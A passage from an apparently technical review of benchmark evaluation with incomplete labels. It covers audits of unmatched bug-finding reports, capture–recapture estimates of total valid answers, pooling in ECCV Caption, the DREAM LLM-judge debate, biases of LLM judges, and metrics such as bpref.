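One of the authors also graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts or the names of the models:

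| Author's verdict | Panel: valid | Panel: invalid | Panel: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 |

Paina and colleagues report that the author and the panel agreed on 93% of the 131 findings on which both reached a verdict. The panel confirmed every finding that the author accepted, but also 9 of the 28 that the author rejected. If the author's verdicts are correct, the panel's sensitivity is 100% but its specificity is only 68%. The correction formula then lowers the valid share of unmatched findings from 84% to about 76%, and corrected precision from 85% to 78%, with an interval of roughly 71% to 84%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from 28 findings.

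The author's uncertainty about 43 of the 180 findings is a bigger problem than the panel's errors, because the correction assumes that these findings resemble the rest. The share of real bugs in the sample would be 57% if none of the 43 were valid and 81% if all of them were. Even the lower figure is about eight times the measured precision, so the claim that most of the reports are real still holds, though the figure of 85% is probably a little high.

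### Valid bugs and wanted bugs

If the agents find real bugs, one reason so few of them are ones that maintainers fixed is that PROBE covers only 18 months of fixes, and maintainers had not yet addressed many of the original bugs.

Paina and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the rate at which fixes arrived. They took the sequence of bug-fixing changes in each project and noted where in the sequence each of the original bugs was fixed. They counted time in such changes instead of days, because maintainers have busy and quiet months. If the old bugs were running out, their fixes would become rarer towards the end. Paina and colleagues fitted three standard curves to this decline and extended them, assuming that maintainers keep working at the same pace:

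| Original bugs fixed | Exponential curve | Weibull curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 5,195 | 5,326 | 5,884 |
| Within 10 years | 7,197 | 7,471 | 9,389 |
| Eventually | 13,030 | 15,089 | 747,859 |

If an agent reported exactly the bugs that maintainers will fix within five years, its measured precision would be at most 47%, because the lowest estimate is 5,195 such bugs and only 2,457 are on record. Under the highest estimate of the bugs that will be fixed within ten years, the figure would be 26%. Paina and colleagues therefore put the ceiling on a perfect bug finder's measured precision at 26% to 47%.

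As a test, they fitted the curves to the first half of each project's sequence and predicted the second half. The curves predicted between 928 and 1,008 fixes of old bugs, close to the actual 1,049, but predicting the next nine months is much easier than predicting ten years. In the last row, the predictions of three curves that fit the same period about equally well differ by a factor of more than fifty, so the data can't be used to predict the distant future reliably.

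The range is also not a strict limit, because an agent could do better by reporting only the bugs that maintainers are likely to fix soon. When Paina and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a whole project and a simple prompt, it reported only 65 bugs across all 20 projects, and 32.3% of them matched a recorded bug, compared with 7.0% when it searched every batch of files. The low precision of the main results is therefore partly due to the thorough search.

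Slow fixing explains only part of the gap. Agents were no more likely to find bugs that maintainers fixed early than those fixed late, so Paina and colleagues extrapolated to all bugs that maintainers would fix within ten years. They estimated that counting these would raise precision to between 21% and 27%. If 85% of the findings are valid, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents report would remain unfixed after ten years.

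The agents' findings and the maintainers' fixes also differ in the kinds of bugs they cover. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons account for 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that handles some kinds of supported input but misses another accounts for 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Maintainers also fix more bugs that appear only on a particular platform or software version, which an agent is unlikely to notice by reading source code. Even among bugs of the same type, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other more than with the maintainers' fixes, by a median factor of 6.3.

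Whether a missing label is an error therefore depends on whether the benchmark is meant to reward *valid* outputs or only *wanted* ones. A real bug that nobody would bother to fix is a missing positive if the task is to find bugs, but counting it as wrong may be right if the task is to find bugs worth a maintainer's time. PROBE's labels cannot show which unfixed bugs are unwanted, because maintainers may not know about a bug or may lack the time to fix it. Paina and colleagues argue that lack of time is not the only obstacle, because unfixed bugs differ in type from fixed ones. But that difference could also arise because maintainers don't know about some bugs, since users tend to report the ones they can see. A more direct test would be to send maintainers a random sample of the agents' findings, each with a proposed fix.

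*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to what developers want. It tests programs that comment on proposed code changes (pull requests) and counts a comment as useful if the developer acted on it. Experts who read 150 of these comments judged that 61% pointed to real problems. Programs whose comments the experts judged more accurate also tended to have more comments acted on (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 programs). Validity and usefulness are clearly related here, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain with so few programs.

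### Audits that found fewer valid outputs

PROBE's result does not hold for every system with low precision. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and had agents look for them by clicking through the pages. The applications also had bugs that were not planted, so a report that matched no planted defect could still be correct. Wang and colleagues checked 20 unmatched reports from each of five agents by repeating the agent's steps and reading the source code. The last column below gives corrected precision, assuming all matched reports are valid.

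| Agent | Measured precision | Valid among 20 unmatched reports | Corrected precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 31.2% | 11 | 69% (55–82%) |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.5% | 8 | 48% (32–66%) |
| Simple agent with GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.6% | 4 | 24% (13–45%) |
| Simple agent with Qwen3.7-Plus | 7.3% | 2 | 17% (10–35%) |
| Simple agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0% | 1 | 15% (11–31%) |

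Most unmatched reports from the three simple agents were false alarms. The audit widened the best agent's lead because that agent also found the most bugs that nobody had planted. Assuming that all agents have the same share of valid unmatched outputs would have hidden this, so each system needs its own sample.

Twenty reports are enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not to rank the three simple agents. Estimating a share near one half to within ten percentage points takes about 100 outputs, and estimating it to within five points takes about 400. Wang and colleagues also took ten reports from real projects and ten from AI-made imitations of commercial websites, regardless of the agent's actual mix of the two, so the corrected figures are approximate. For a more accurate estimate, an evaluator would weight each group by its share of the unmatched reports.

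In an older example, most of the answers presumed wrong were in fact wrong. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, tested models that look for duplicate questions on Quora, using a collection of about 8.8 billion question pairs. They counted a pair as a duplicate only if it was labeled as one or the two questions were linked by a chain of labeled duplicates, and presumed that all other pairs were different. Their best model had a precision of 8.2% when it had found 20% of the known duplicates.

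Mussmann and colleagues then read 100 of the pairs that counted as errors, half from pairs of similar questions and half from the rest. The presumed label was right for 72% of the similar pairs and 92% of the others. Many of the errors were obvious, such as one model's match of "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?". They weighted the two groups by size to estimate the true precision at 9.5%, and concluded that the presumed labels were good enough for the rest of their work.

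The rise from 8.2% to 9.5% is too small. The formula removes the mislabelled pairs from the errors but does not add them to the correct answers. The two precision figures imply that about 15% of the presumed errors were real duplicates. Counting these as correct gives a precision of 0.082 + 0.918 × 0.15 = 22%, with an interval of about 16% to 28%. The model's recall would also change, because the labels miss some of the duplicates it should find.

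The example still supports the general point, because nobody could have told the two cases apart from their measured precision, which was 7% or 8% in both. After the full correction, nearly four-fifths of the model's outputs were still wrong, compared with perhaps a fifth in PROBE. The example also shows that when measured precision is very low, a small share of valid answers among the unmatched outputs is enough to multiply it.

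### Estimating the total by capture–recapture

An audit covers only what a system returned. To estimate true recall or coverage, an evaluator also needs to know how many valid answers exist. Ecologists face the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

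For a benchmark, two separate searches for valid answers take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second search) / found by both

For example, in the human check of D-MERIT's labels on 23 queries, the labels contained 990 relevant passages, the raters' pool contained 346, and 311 were in both. The labels therefore contained 90% of what the raters found. If they also contain 90% of the relevant passages the raters missed, the total would be 990 × 346 / 311, or about 1,101. The labels and the pool together contain 1,025 different passages, so about 76 would be missing from both.

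If chance were the only source of error, the total would be between about 1,070 and 1,130. But that range holds only if every passage counted is valid, and in a separate check a human rater rejected 22% of D-MERIT's labels. The range also requires that a passage found by one search be no more likely than any other to be found by the second, which is rarely true because some answers are easier to find than others.

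Suppose that there are 100 valid answers, half of them easy and half hard. Two searches each find 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones:

| | Easy answers | Hard answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by search A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by search B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, although there are actually 100 valid answers. The searches overlap heavily because both find mostly easy answers, and under the formula a heavy overlap implies that few answers remain to be found. If search B were instead good at finding the hard answers and poor at finding the easy ones, the two searches would share only 16 answers and the estimate would be about 156. In practice the estimate is usually too low, because answers that are hard for one search to find tend to be hard for another.

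*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this bias. Language models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. On average, two reviews by the same model together found 64 of the errors (42.7%), and 52% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both. If these averages describe a typical pair, each review found about 49 errors and they shared 33, so capture–recapture would put the total at 71, less than half the true number.

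When the second review came from a different model, the two reviews together found 56.7% of the errors, and their overlap was lower, at about 41%. The same rough calculation gives a total of 103 errors. Using different models reduces the bias, but the estimate is still far below 150. Song could not separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

PROBE shows the same bias without planted errors. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on the same projects. Each run produced about 2,640 distinct findings, and another run repeated 57% of them on average. Capture–recapture on two such runs estimates a total of about 4,600 findings, but the ten runs together produced 7,472 distinct ones.

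More runs do not solve the problem if the method still assumes that all findings are equally easy to detect. A model with that assumption, fitted to all ten runs, estimated a total of 7,577, which would leave only about 100 to discover. Yet the last five runs had added nearly 1,800 new findings, with no sign that new ones were about to run out. The only model that Paina and colleagues could not reject assumes a core of findings that turn up in almost every run and an endless supply of rare ones, so it gives no total.

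A program of fixed size contains a limited number of bugs, so if an agent keeps reporting new findings, more and more of them must be false. Evaluators should therefore check findings for validity before they apply capture–recapture. Otherwise, the estimate will include false findings as well as real bugs.

Planted answers offer another way to estimate the total. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the defects that Wang and colleagues had planted. If it finds the applications' own bugs at the same rate, the total number of those bugs is the number it reported divided by 0.726. This assumption is more plausible because the planted defects were modelled on real bug fixes. But bugs that survived the developers' own testing may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case this estimate would also be too low.

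Human search can run into the same difficulty. CodeReviewBench includes a fixed set of 50 pull requests in which experts listed 136 problems. Zhang and colleagues report that people have reviewed these pull requests several times and that each pass found real problems the previous one had missed, with no evidence that the list was nearing completion. They do not say how many new problems each pass found, which we would need to know to estimate how many remain.

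Comments from the programs under test allow a partial estimate. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar comments from 20 programs and found 41 concerns that were missing from the experts' list but raised by at least three different families of programs. Some were clearly real, such as an off-by-one error that ten programs reported. Others were minor points that the experts may have left out on purpose. Programs trained on similar data can also make the same mistake. If all 41 concerns are valid, the list covers at most 77% of the problems in those pull requests. Six of the listed problems, four of them minor matters of style, were found by none of the 20 programs, and at least three other entries on the list were wrong or debatable.

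## Finding and adding the missing answers

To add missing answers to a benchmark, an evaluator first uses search systems or other models to propose candidates, because nobody can check every possible question-answer pair. People or language models then judge the candidates. The evaluator merges the accepted ones with the old labels and re-scores every system on the merged set. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) points out that old and new results are not comparable without this re-scoring, because the old scores count unjudged documents as irrelevant.

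Most of the difficulty is in proposing candidate answers and judging whether they are valid. Valid answers that nobody proposes stay missing, and a lenient judge adds invalid ones.

### Pooling and the systems outside the pool

In document search, the candidates usually come from pooling the top *k* results of several systems, where *k* is called the *pool depth*. *Completing Missing Annotation*, for example, pooled the top ten results of 25 systems for 3,657 queries. This could have produced 250 candidates per query, but the systems' results overlapped so much that there were only about 81.

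*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains the reasoning behind the method. If the pool draws on enough good and varied systems, it should contain most of the relevant documents, so counting everything else as irrelevant should do little harm.

Assessors have judged all of the top *k* results from systems that contributed to the pool, but not all of those from later systems. Suppose an old system has six relevant documents in its top ten and scores 0.6. A new system has eight, but three of them appeared in no earlier system's top ten. Those three count as irrelevant, so the new system scores 0.5 and ranks below the old one.

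Systems that work differently from those used to build the pool lose the most. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) used simulated pools in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* to show that pools built only from traditional word-matching systems can bias the scores of neural ones. Newer neural systems now face the same problem. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested Rank1, a *re-ranker* (a program that reorders search results) that writes out its reasoning first. On three TREC collections, assessors had judged only 71% to 88% of the passages in its top ten, compared with 95% to 99% for older re-rankers. Rank1 scored lower than most of them, and Meng and colleagues suspect that many of its unjudged passages are relevant.

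Builders can test for this bias before any new system arrives. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) describes the *leave-out-uniques* test, in which builders delete the relevant documents that only one team found and rescore every system. If that team's systems fall in the ranking, a new system would probably be ranked too low as well.

The result of a leave-out test depends on whether the builders leave out single systems or whole teams. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which covers search across languages, reports that leaving out one system at a time gave almost the same ranking (τ near 0.99). But each team had submitted several similar systems, so when one was left out, the team's other systems had usually found the same documents. The organisers therefore also left out whole teams, which is closer to what happens when a new system is scored.

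*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) left out whole families of systems on four collections. Ten pairs of systems changed order on one collection, eight on another, one on the third and none on the fourth, where the families overlapped more. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined corrected all 19 changes in order, necessarily so because it restored the labels that the test had removed. In practice, this remedy requires that the judge is still available and applies the same standard as before.

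A more varied pool leaves fewer valid answers unrecorded from the start. *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (2020) found that the number of contributing groups mattered most for the quality of a collection, and that larger collections need more groups. If too few groups take part, organisers can run extra systems themselves; *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) reports 71 such baseline runs. Human searchers can also help. In TREC-8, an early collection, they found most of the relevant documents that only one participant found, and automatic systems' scores barely fell when their own unique finds were deleted.

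### ECCV Caption: pooling applied to photographs

In 2022, Chun and colleagues used pooling to repair MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Five image-search models with different designs and training data proposed the candidates, and one model's first choice was usually not among another's top three. For each of 1,333 captions and 1,261 photographs, every model returned its five best matches, which gave 46,424 different caption-photograph pairs.

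Crowd workers judged 43,200 pairs in batches of 20. Each batch contained one recorded pair and one random pair as controls. If a worker got a control wrong, the researchers checked the batch by hand, and they rejected 807 of 2,969 batches. The random pairs were easy controls, so they show little about how workers judged pairs that were wrong but close to correct.

The workers accepted 21,995 pairs, about half of the total. Chun and colleagues merged these with the original labels and with those of CrissCrossed Captions, an earlier extension of MS-COCO. The resulting benchmark, ECCV Caption, has 17.9 captions per photograph instead of 5, and 8.5 photographs per caption instead of 1.

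They also used the workers' verdicts to check three existing sets of labels. Coverage in this table is the share of accepted pairs that each set contains:

| Labels | Captions for a photograph: label precision | Captions for a photograph: coverage | Photographs for a caption: label precision | Photographs for a caption: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MS-COCO | 96.9% | 21.1% | 96.4% | 13.8% |
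| CrissCrossed Captions | 95.5% | 23.0% | 93.2% | 16.1% |
| Plausible Match | 65.3% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 61.8% |

CrissCrossed Captions collected human ratings for 89,555 pairs of photographs and captions. It selected candidates by comparing captions with other captions, which misses many photographs that a caption fits. Coverage rose by only about two percentage points, and the ranking of 25 models by Recall@1 did not change.

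Plausible Match uses MS-COCO's list of the objects in each photograph instead of human judges. In its strictest version, a caption matches every photograph that contains the same kinds of object as the caption's own photograph. This finds the second tennis player, because both photographs contain a racket, but it also matches a dog asleep on a sofa with a dog jumping off one. Coverage is more than four times that of the original labels for captions, but more than two-fifths of the matches are wrong.

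### New labels and a new metric

With several valid answers per query, a benchmark can measure more than whether the first result is right. Chun and colleagues recommend *mAP@R*, where *R* is the number of recorded answers for a query. The score for one query is

AP@R = (1/*R*) × Σ *P*(*i*) × *m*<sub>i</sub>, summed over the first *R* results

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if result *i* is a recorded answer and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*i*) is the precision of the first *i* results. The average over all queries is mAP@R. A system scores higher when it finds more of the answers and ranks them nearer the top.

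Chun and colleagues asked people to choose between rankings of different quality and turned 3,200 choices into preference scores. The table shows the metrics for a query with eight recorded answers:

| Ranking | Recorded answer in first place | Recorded answer in top five | AP@R | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first result is wrong | No | Yes | 66.0% | 70.9 |
| Only the first result is right | Yes | Yes | 12.5% | 13.2 |
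| First five wrong, the rest right | No | No | 10.3% | 10.7 |
| Only the fifth result is right | No | Yes | 2.5% | 4.9 |
| All wrong | No | No | 0% | 0.4 |

The scores follow AP@R closely, but the published vote counts don't match these labels. In those counts, the ranking with five wrong results at the top beats every other ranking, including the one with a single error. Some labels must be mixed up, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

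Chun and colleagues ranked 25 models by mAP@R on the new labels. This ranking agreed poorly with the usual MS-COCO ranking (τ = 0.47), with about a quarter of model pairs in a different order. Some of the disagreement comes from the change of metric, because the usual ranking uses Recall@1. With Recall@1 on both sets of labels, τ is 0.72.

Even that comparison is not quite between equivalent tests, because models search 1,000 photographs at a time in the usual test and all 5,000 in ECCV Caption. Against the 5,000-photograph version of the original test, τ is 0.65 when only the labels change and 0.39 when the metric changes too. When the new labels are kept and only the metric changes, τ is 0.74. The labels and the metric therefore contribute about equally to the difference.

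### The proposing models shape the ranking

The choice of proposing models also affects the result. Chun and colleagues scored the five models on the labels that each of them had proposed. The table shows how often a model's first photograph for a caption was valid, with half credit for a partial match:

| Source of the labels | Score of PVSE | Score of VSRN | Score of PCME | Score of ViLT | Score of CLIP |
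|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by PVSE | 76.5% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 59.5% | 51.7% |
| Proposed by VSRN | 63.6% | 80.1% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| Proposed by PCME | 67.6% | 69.0% | 77.3% | 58.8% | 52.6% |
| Proposed by ViLT | 45.3% | 51.1% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 42.8% |
| Proposed by CLIP | 42.0% | 47.2% | 44.1% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| All five together | 76.6% | 80.1% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 64.3% |

Every model ranks first or ties for first on its own labels, because workers had judged all of its top results. ViLT moves from fourth of the five models on the full set to first on its own labels, and CLIP moves from last to a tie for first.

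On average, scores came closer to those on the full set as more models proposed candidates. But Chun and colleagues used the pool from all five models as the full set, so the difference had to reach zero at five. Their result therefore can't show whether five models are enough to test a sixth fairly.

Pool bias may explain some of the gains that two of the proposing models made in the final ranking. VSRN rose from 11th by Recall@1 on the original 5,000-photograph test to 2nd by mAP@R on ECCV Caption, and PCME rose from 16th to 3rd. But CLIP, which also proposed candidates, fell from 15th to 23rd, so contributing to the pool doesn't guarantee a high place.

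### DREAM: two language models debate each candidate

Crowd workers are slow and expensive, so many builders now use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that decides whether a candidate is valid. A single judge can accept far too many invalid candidates. *Completing Missing Annotation* tested one that accepted 97.5% of relevant passages but also accepted half of the irrelevant ones.

The paper's alternative, DREAM, uses two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B. One starts by arguing that the passage is relevant, the other that it is not. Both receive the question and its known answers. In each round they criticise each other's arguments, quote evidence from the passage and give a new verdict. If they agree, their verdict becomes the label. If they still disagree after two rounds, three crowd workers with access to the debate decide by majority.

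The test used 700 query-passage pairs labelled by experts:

| Method | Irrelevant passages rejected | Relevant passages accepted | Average | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |
| One LLM judge | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LLM judge that passes on its least confident cases | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| Same method, more cases passed on | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 50% |
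| DREAM | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |

DREAM's accuracy of 95.2% is the average of the two rates. For the automatic methods, the table covers only the cases they decided without people. DREAM's accuracy is 95.1% when the crowd workers' decisions are included, and 93.3% when another language model settles the disputes instead. Using more rounds, more agents or a mixture of model families did not improve the results.

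The builders then found the 29,824 missing passages by running DREAM on 116,622 candidates from seven search collections. People had to judge 4,056 of the candidates, at a cost of about $506.

Some of these additions are probably wrong. DREAM, including its human decisions, accepted 8.2% of the irrelevant passages in the test. If it accepted the same share of irrelevant passages among all the candidates, about 7,700 of the added passages, or a quarter, would be irrelevant. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 700 pairs, but it shows how a small error rate can produce many wrong additions when most candidates are irrelevant.

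The paper offers some evidence that the repair worked. When the builders added the 25 search systems to the pool in random order, each new system contributed fewer new passages, and the last ones contributed almost none. However, many of the 25 work alike, so a different kind of system could still find passages they missed.

The other sign is that search success became a better predictor of whether a language model would answer correctly from the results. The search and the answer either both succeeded or both failed for 84% of queries, up from 70%. More lenient labels could also produce some of this increase, by counting failed searches as successes on questions that the model answered correctly anyway.

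### Classifiers trained for one query

DREAM needs the answers to each question in advance. For queries without a known answer, Gienapp and colleagues train a separate classifier for each query, using one assessor's labels. They start from monoT5, a re-ranker that already estimates relevance, and adjust a small set of added weights. The classifier learns that assessor's standard for that query and is useless for any other query.

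Gienapp and colleagues compared these classifiers with five language models under several prompts, using TREC data from 2020. They measured agreement with the assessors using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. α was 0.81 for classifiers trained on 64 labels per query, 0.88 for those trained on 256, and 0.32 to 0.58 for the language models. The result for 64 labels is more informative because assessors had judged only about 211 passages per query on average.

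The difference was smaller when search systems were ranked by *nDCG@10*, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The classifiers' rankings correlated with the assessors' rankings at 0.84 to 0.89 (Spearman's ρ), and the language models' at 0.64 to 0.85. Counting unjudged passages as irrelevant gave only 0.33. Language models can therefore rank systems fairly well even when their individual labels are poor, as long as they are equally lenient towards all systems.

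### Judges that accept too much

LLM judges are often lenient. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with TREC assessors on yes-or-no labels. In 19% to 45% of all cases, the models accepted a passage that the assessors had rejected. In 2% to 11%, they rejected one that the assessors had accepted.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of relevance. TREC assessors use four grades, and the yes-or-no version counts the second-lowest, "related", as irrelevant. About 17% of the passages have that grade, and a model could reasonably call many of them relevant. But it is harder to excuse the models' tendency, also reported by Yu and colleagues, to give a passage a lower grade after another model had summarised it, even though a check had found that the meaning was the same.

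The models' confidence did not help identify the errors either. On one collection, Gemma's average confidence was 98.7% when it rightly called a passage relevant and 98.9% when it wrongly did so. This may explain why sending the least confident cases to people worked much less well than DREAM, even though people judged the same share of cases in both.

Whether leniency matters depends partly on the metric. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 14,469 Brazilian legal documents with 46 queries. Up to four experts graded each of 812 query-document pairs for relevance, and three language models, each with two prompts, graded the same pairs. The experts marked 57% to 67% of their pairs as irrelevant, while the models marked 26% to 52% as irrelevant.

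Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels and compared the results with the ranking from the experts' average grades:

| Metric | What it measures | τ, language models | τ, single experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | Relevant documents in the top ten, weighted by grade and position | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
| MRR | 1 ÷ the position of the first relevant document, averaged over queries | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |
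| P@10 | Precision in the top ten | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| R@10 | Recall in the top ten | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |

Researchers commonly treat two rankings as equivalent if their τ is at least 0.9. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that language models' labels may be suitable for comparing systems on nDCG@10 and MRR, but not on P@10 or R@10. The figures for single experts are low partly because two experts left about a tenth of the pairs unjudged.

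The difference between metrics may not hold elsewhere. With 15 systems, a τ of 0.92 means about four pairs are in the wrong order, and a τ of 0.87 about seven. The systems' P@10 scores all lay between 0.14 and 0.19, so small changes could reorder them, and eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same word-matching method. Gienapp and colleagues found that language models reproduced P@10 rankings slightly better than nDCG@10 rankings, which is the reverse pattern.

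The case against using lenient labels to report the *level* of precision is stronger, because every wrongly accepted document in the top ten directly raises the score. The Brazilian study also tested only whether models can replace experts on the same pairs, not whether they can fill gaps in the labels.

### When similar models rank and judge

A re-ranker puts the documents it scores as most relevant at the top. If a similar model then judges those documents, it will tend to agree with the re-ranker, even when the re-ranker is wrong. Researchers call this *circularity*. It affects the labels as well as the scores, because errors that both models make add wrong answers to the benchmark and keep valid ones out.

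Meng and colleagues measured the effect with eight re-rankers from three families. They used each one as a judge to score all eight, along with plain BM25. Every judge tended to give its highest scores to its own re-ranker and others in the same family. The smaller and larger RankLLaMA models each ranked themselves first and the other second. Judges from the two older families also rated Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to BM25.

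Good average agreement with people does not show that a judge is reliable. In 40% to 50% of comparisons, these judges matched or beat a leading LLM judge in agreement with TREC assessors or in ranking the systems submitted to TREC.

Gienapp and colleagues argue that their classifiers avoid circularity because a classifier for one query can't serve as a general search system. But they build the classifiers on monoT5, one of the models that favoured itself in Meng and colleagues' tests. Training on an assessor's labels may remove that bias, but testing the classifiers on systems that use monoT5 would be more convincing.

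### Choosing pool depth, judges and the human share

The pool should extend at least as far down each ranking as the metric does. For P@10, that means judging the top ten results of every system under comparison. ECCV Caption's pool is too shallow. On average, mAP@R covers the top 8.5 photographs per caption and 17.9 captions per photograph, but workers saw only the top five from each proposing model. Any result they did not see counts as wrong unless it was already recorded as correct.

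The acceptance rate for the lowest-ranked results in the pool shows whether to include more results from each system. In ECCV Caption, workers accepted 81% to 86% of the models' first results and still accepted 61% to 69% of their fifth. Many valid matches must therefore lie further down the rankings. If the rate has dropped close to zero, the money is better spent on adding a different kind of search system. Leaving out one family of systems at a time shows whether the pool is varied enough.

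A deeper pool also needs a stricter judge, because valid answers may be rarer far down a ranking. With DREAM's error rates, about 20% of the accepted answers are wrong if a quarter of the candidates are valid, but about 61% are wrong if only 5% are valid. The evaluator should therefore measure how often the judge accepts near misses, and have people check the accepted candidates if the expected share of errors is too high.

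The best judge depends on what the benchmark already contains. A debate like DREAM's suits questions with known answers. If a query already has 100 to 200 human labels, a classifier trained on them is probably more reliable than a prompted language model. If a new query has neither known answers nor human labels, the only options are people or a prompted model, and the model should come from a different family than the systems under test.

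Human reviewers should spend some of their time on a random sample, to measure the judge's errors, and the rest on cases where judges disagree. Requests for definitions, questions about policy and ambiguous queries deserve extra attention. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, found that disagreements between language models and people are concentrated in particular groups of similar query-document pairs, and that the recurring failures most often involved these three kinds of query. In these cases the models both missed relevant documents and accepted irrelevant ones.

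People who check the random sample should not see the model's verdict, because seeing its verdict or arguments can lead them to agree too readily. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier Brazilian collection in which an expert reviewed a language model's labels and agreed with all of them. The collection's builders warned that this kind of review invites confirmation bias. Showing the arguments can still help on disputed cases, where reading DREAM's debate raised crowd workers' accuracy from 87.3% to 92.0%.

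## Scoring systems when some outputs remain unjudged

Benchmark builders stop judging when their budget runs out, and later systems return items that no assessor has seen. If nobody can judge these items now, the evaluator still has to score them somehow. Suppose a system returns five results, of which the first is valid, the third is invalid and the other three are unjudged. The evaluator has four options:

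| Method | Treatment of the three unjudged items | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | None is valid | 20% |
| Delete them before scoring | Only the two judged items count | 50% |
| Estimate from a random sample | Half are valid, as among the judged items | 50% |
| Report bounds | Anything from none to all may be valid | 20% to 80% |

Deleting and estimating give the same score here because precision ignores the order of the results, but they can give different scores when the measure depends on rank. Which score is most accurate depends on why the three items are unjudged. Counting them as wrong is accurate only if assessors have already found nearly every valid item.

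### Scoring only the judged items

A *condensed list* is a system's list of results with the unjudged items removed. Judged items further down move up, and the evaluator then applies the usual metrics. If assessors judged a random sample of the results, the share of valid items will be about the same in the condensed list as in the full one.

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a metric called *bpref* that also uses only judged items. It lowers a system's score each time the system ranks an item judged invalid above one judged valid:

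bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*<sub>r</sub> / *R*), summed over the valid items that the system returns

*R* is the number of items judged valid for the query. *n*<sub>r</sub> is the number of items judged invalid and ranked above valid item *r*, counting only the first *R* items judged invalid in the results.

Suppose that assessors know of two valid items for the query above, and that the system ranks one first and the other eighth, with only unjudged items between fifth and eighth place. The item in eighth place has one judged invalid item above it, so it contributes 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The item in first place contributes 1, so bpref is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The score would be the same if the lower valid item were in fourth place instead of eighth, because unjudged items don't affect bpref.

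Buckley and Voorhees tested how missing judgements affect the system rankings that different metrics produce. They took three TREC collections, each with the results of 73 to 124 system runs. For each query, they kept a random share of the items judged valid and the same share of those judged invalid, at 16 levels from 90% down to 1%. At each level, they ranked the systems with each metric and used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking with the same metric's ranking on all labels. For bpref, they used a variant called bpref-10, which replaces *R* with *R* + 10 in the penalty, because the original is too coarse for queries with only one or two valid items.

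With bpref-10, τ stayed above 0.9 until only 25% of the labels were left on one collection and 50% on the noisiest one. Rankings by average precision and by precision in the top *R* results changed sooner. Rankings by precision in the top ten also changed early, but on the noisiest collection they were slightly more stable than rankings by bpref-10 once 40% or fewer of the labels remained. The results for the smallest label sets mean little because, with 5% of the labels, between 26% and 40% of queries had only one valid item left.

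The main limitation is that Buckley and Voorhees removed labels at random. They say bpref is a valid measure if, at any given rank, a valid item is as likely to have been judged as an invalid one. They warn that a good system of a new kind could break this condition by returning invalid items that no earlier system ranked highly.

Condensed lists have largely replaced bpref. *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the simplicity of condensed lists and to earlier experiments in which they worked better. One weakness of bpref's formula is that an error at the very top of the list hardly affects the score when a query has many known valid items. If a query has 100 known valid items and a system ranks an invalid item first and a valid one second, the valid item still earns 0.99 of its full credit, whereas average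 precision on the condensed list would give it 0.5.

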